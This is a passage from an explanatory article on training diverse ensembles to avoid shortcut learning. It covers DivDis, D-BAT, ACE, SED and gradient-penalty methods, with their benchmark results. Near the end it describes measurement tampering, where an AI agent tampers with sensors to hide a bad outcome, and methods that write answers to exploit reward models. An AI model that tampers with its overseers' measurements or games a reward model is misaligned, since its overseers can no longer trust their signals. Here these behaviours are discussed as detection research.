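Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone is not enough for this training to work. With four unlabelled photographs, seven rules can each differ from all the others on at least two photographs, even though six of the rules are right about only two photographs and the seventh is wrong about all four. With 1,024 photographs, 2,047 rules can each differ from all the others on at least half of the photographs, even though none is right about more than half. The proof shows that any success depends partly on what the network tends to learn. It does not mean the training will fail in practice, because real networks do not choose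 freely among all possible rules.

Adding models did not help in their experiments. On Waterbirds, going from two DivDis heads to five changed the best head's worst-group accuracy from 49.4% to 48.4%. D-BAT's second model reached 57.1%, but its third, fourth and fifth stayed near 45%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. The researchers suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to minimise.

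The extra labels needed to choose among more models are not the main obstacle. By the formula Lee and colleagues proved, going from two heads to 96 raises the number of randomly chosen labels needed to pick the best head with 95% confidence only from 36 to 67, if its error rate is 0.5 lower than the next best head's. With 96 heads, the best two will probably have much closer error rates, but then choosing the wrong one of them does little harm.

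### Disagreement for the wrong reason

Models can also satisfy a disagreement penalty without learning anything useful. Two heads that both rely on the ground could still disagree about cows on sand by also using the photograph's brightness, as long as brightness does not affect their answers on the training photographs. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ACE, has this weakness.

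Tasks with many classes give models even more ways to disagree. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of five models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They first tried the losses from DivDis and D-BAT, using a separate set of pictures as the unlabelled data. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five models averaged only 1.04 different answers per photograph, against 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble. They trained only the last two layers of each network and trained all the models together, so this was not a full test of D-BAT.

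Their own method, SED, needs no separate unlabelled data. It rewards disagreement on the training photographs that the ensemble finds hardest, and saves computation by comparing only one random pair of models at a time. One SED ensemble gave an average of 5.00 different answers per photograph on both the corrupted photographs and ordinary test photographs. At most one of five different answers can be right, so its members must have been wrong at least about 80% of the time on average.

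The ensemble's disagreement could still help flag corrupted photographs, because a finer measure of it was slightly higher on them than on ordinary ones. A different SED ensemble, selected for detecting unfamiliar kinds of object, gave an average of 1.36 different answers per ordinary photograph and more than 4 per photograph of unfamiliar objects. SED could also improve predictions. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that tend to fool standard networks, averaging the predictions of five SED models gave the right answer 43.0% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a single model.

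### Disagreeing only where the models already differ

ACE tries to avoid forced disagreement by leaving most of the unlabelled inputs out of the disagreement loss. Like DivDis, it trains several heads together, but the engineer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose the bound is 10% and a batch contains 100 unlabelled photographs. For each photograph, ACE multiplies the probability that head 1 gives to "cow" by the probability that head 2 gives to "camel". It takes the five photographs with the highest products and trains head 1 to answer "cow" and head 2 to answer "camel" on them. It then does the same with the labels swapped for another five. The remaining 90 photographs don't affect this loss.

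Small differences between the heads therefore grow into confident disagreements, but the heads can still agree on photographs where both clues point the same way. ACE starts with a bound of zero and gradually raises it, so the heads begin with only their clearest disagreements.

An animal head and a ground head can have a loss of zero if the batch contains at least five photographs of each conflicting kind. Daniels and colleagues prove that this is possible at any mix rate at or above the bound, provided the bound also holds for each direction of disagreement. In their experiments, though, the bound had to be fairly close to the true rate. ACE with a bound of 10% was the best method at a mix rate of 10%, but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it was the best at mix rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that.

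They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds, where some training images contradict the shortcut. The two heads or models should learn the bird and the background:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on the bird | Average accuracy on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
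| ACE, bound of 50% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

DivDis and the better version of ACE differed in accuracy on the bird by no more than the variation between runs. ACE separated the two clues much better, as its accuracy on the background shows. D-BAT's average accuracy on the bird was only 60.2%, but rose to 89.6% when the researchers gave one of the two models labels for the background. This suggests that contradicting the first model is useful only if that model has learned one clue without the other. Training in sequence relies on simplicity bias to make the first model do this, and may fail when neither clue is much simpler than the other.

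To choose the bound without target labels, Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with a range of bounds and looked for where the loss on held-back data began to rise. In theory, the loss rises once the bound exceeds the true mix rate, because ACE then has to force disagreement on photographs where the rules agree. The signal was strong on artificial images and moderate on real ones. But they set the threshold for what counted as a rise partly by looking at the true mix rates and test results, so the threshold may not work as well on new data.

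### When no unlabelled data contain the conflict

If every available cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, none of these penalties can separate the animal from the ground. SED's hard training examples don't solve this, because a photograph can be hard even when the animal and the ground suggest the same label. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* uses blurring to help ensembles recognise unfamiliar inputs, but that doesn't solve the problem either, because a blurred cow and blurred grass both still suggest "cow".

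One solution is to compare which parts of the input the models respond to, instead of comparing their answers. A model's *input gradient* measures how much a slight change in each part of the input would change the model's highest score. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many models at once and penalise pairs whose gradients point in the same direction on the training examples.

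Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for the animal and one for the ground. A model that uses only the animal has the gradient (1, 0), and one that uses only the ground has (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0, so this pair has no penalty. Two ground models have a penalty of 1. A model that uses both clues equally, with the gradient (0.71, 0.71), has a penalty of 0.71 when paired with a ground model.

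The models all fit the same labels, so they give nearly the same answers on the training examples. On a nearby input, a model's score is roughly its score on the training example plus the effect of the change in input, which depends on its gradient. As inputs move away from the training data, models with different gradients give increasingly different answers, so the method doesn't need an example of the conflict.

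Teney and colleagues tested it on the same kind of four-picture grid that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. The figures show how accurately the best model could use each picture alone, with 50% for guessing:

| Picture | 32 ordinary models | 8 models with the penalty | 96 models with the penalty | Highest accuracy expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
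| House number | 50.0% | 82.1% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 51.2% | 59.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Small photograph | 50.1% | 55.8% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit, so training with new seeds did not help. With the gradient penalty, training more models did help, unlike in the experiments by Benoit and colleagues. The grids contain four separate clues, while Waterbirds has only two obvious ones. When Lee and colleagues compared methods on Waterbirds using just two models, the gradient penalty did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

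The gains on natural images were small. In one task, models had to recognise activities such as climbing after seeing each one only in typical places. The best of 64 models was 67.1% accurate with the penalty and 64.9% without it, but training with another penalty that does not compare models gave 67.0%. On PACS, which tests whether models trained on three styles of picture can recognise objects in a fourth, the best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2% with the penalty.

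Both comparisons used the test labels to pick the best model, so the results look better than an engineer without those labels could expect. As a check, Teney and colleagues took the best model on one PACS style and used it to detect horses and people in a separate collection. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 79.7 and the best ordinary model scored 74.6. Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that any of the models will learn the right rule. With too few models, one may mix the right clue with a wrong one, and with too many, several may each learn only part of the right rule.

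Other methods build in the differences more directly. *DIVE* (2024) trains models to rely on different parts of a graph, which is a set of linked points such as the atoms of a molecule. *Reliable OOD Virtual Screening with Extrapolatory Pseudo-Label Matching* (2024) gives each model a different sample of the training data and a different subset of the features, then trains one network with several heads on the models' predictions. Hiding the ground in a photograph from some of the models would prevent them from using it, but the engineer would have to know which features describe the ground. *DIVERSE* starts from one trained network and searches for small adjustments that keep its accuracy but change its predictions.

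A generative model may also be able to supply the missing inputs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* uses a *diffusion model*, which learns to create images like those in its training set. At certain stages of training, such a model can combine features in new ways, even if those features always appeared together in the images it saw. It might produce a cow on sand after seeing only cows on grass, and the models in an ensemble could then disagree about that image.

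A similar search is possible for language models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes an earlier method, Adv-RM, that trains a generator to write answers that get a high score from one reward model and a lower score from another. The paper's own method trains two models against each other. One writes the alternative that an ensemble of reward models compares with an answer, and the other learns to avoid answers on which the ensemble is easy to exploit. Neither method can find an error that all the reward models share, such as the preference for lists in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

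### When nobody can supply the deciding label

Even when the learned rules are well separated, someone still has to choose which one to use. Teney and colleagues point out that the photographs and labels in their activity task would work equally well for teaching a model to recognise places. One labelled photograph can be enough to choose the right rule for cows and camels, but for other tasks people may be unable to judge which answer is right.

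*Measurement tampering detection* is an example of this. Several sensors report whether an AI agent has achieved a good outcome, and the agent may tamper with them to hide a bad one. The sensors are always accurate in the trusted training examples, so the rules "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" both fit the labels. The rules conflict only when the agent has tampered with the sensors, and a person relying on the sensors would label those cases incorrectly.

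Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on this problem with two small language models. Agents in these data tamper only when the outcome is bad, so the shortcut can be wrong only by answering "good" when the outcome is bad. Where the two heads disagree, the engineer can therefore pick the one that answers "bad", without any labels from the untrusted data. This works only because the engineer knows in advance which way the shortcut will fail.

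The researchers measured how often a method scored a real success above a faked one. On "Diamond in a Vault", the best existing method scored 98.5%, and ACE came within 1 percentage point of it. On "Generated Stories", the best existing method scored 96.1%, followed by ACE, then DivDis, then two simpler methods well behind ACE. The leading method learns from cases where individual sensors contradict one another. ACE doesn't use these contradictions, so it might still work if an agent tampered with every sensor consistently. However, the untrusted examples were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so the heads could disagree about other things.

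Disagreement between reward models can show where to collect human preference labels. But a large spread in their scores may not mean that they rank the answers differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward heads with the same training data and the same frozen language model gave the same answer quite different scores, with a variance between 3 and 14. Some of this spread may be harmless, because preference training only constrains the differences between the scores of competing answers. Adding 5 to every score from one head, for example, does not change how it ranks them.

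*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses such an ensemble to help collect preference data, therefore adds a loss term that keeps each head's scores centred on zero. Another term prevents the heads from all learning the same solution. Centring removes the same kind of constant offset that Jeffares and colleagues found in ensembles they trained to predict numbers.

Sometimes there is no single right label because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a reward model that always chooses the majority's favourite gives no weight to the other 30%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small ensemble so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. Ensembles of eight matched the votes on four data sets better than any single model of this kind could, and most of the gain came from the first six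 models. The models also ranked new answers differently from one another.

Preserving disagreement is not always best, even when the labels are subjective. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compares ensembles trained to preserve disagreement with ensembles trained to suppress it, and finds that the better choice depends on how the people who labelled the data disagree.
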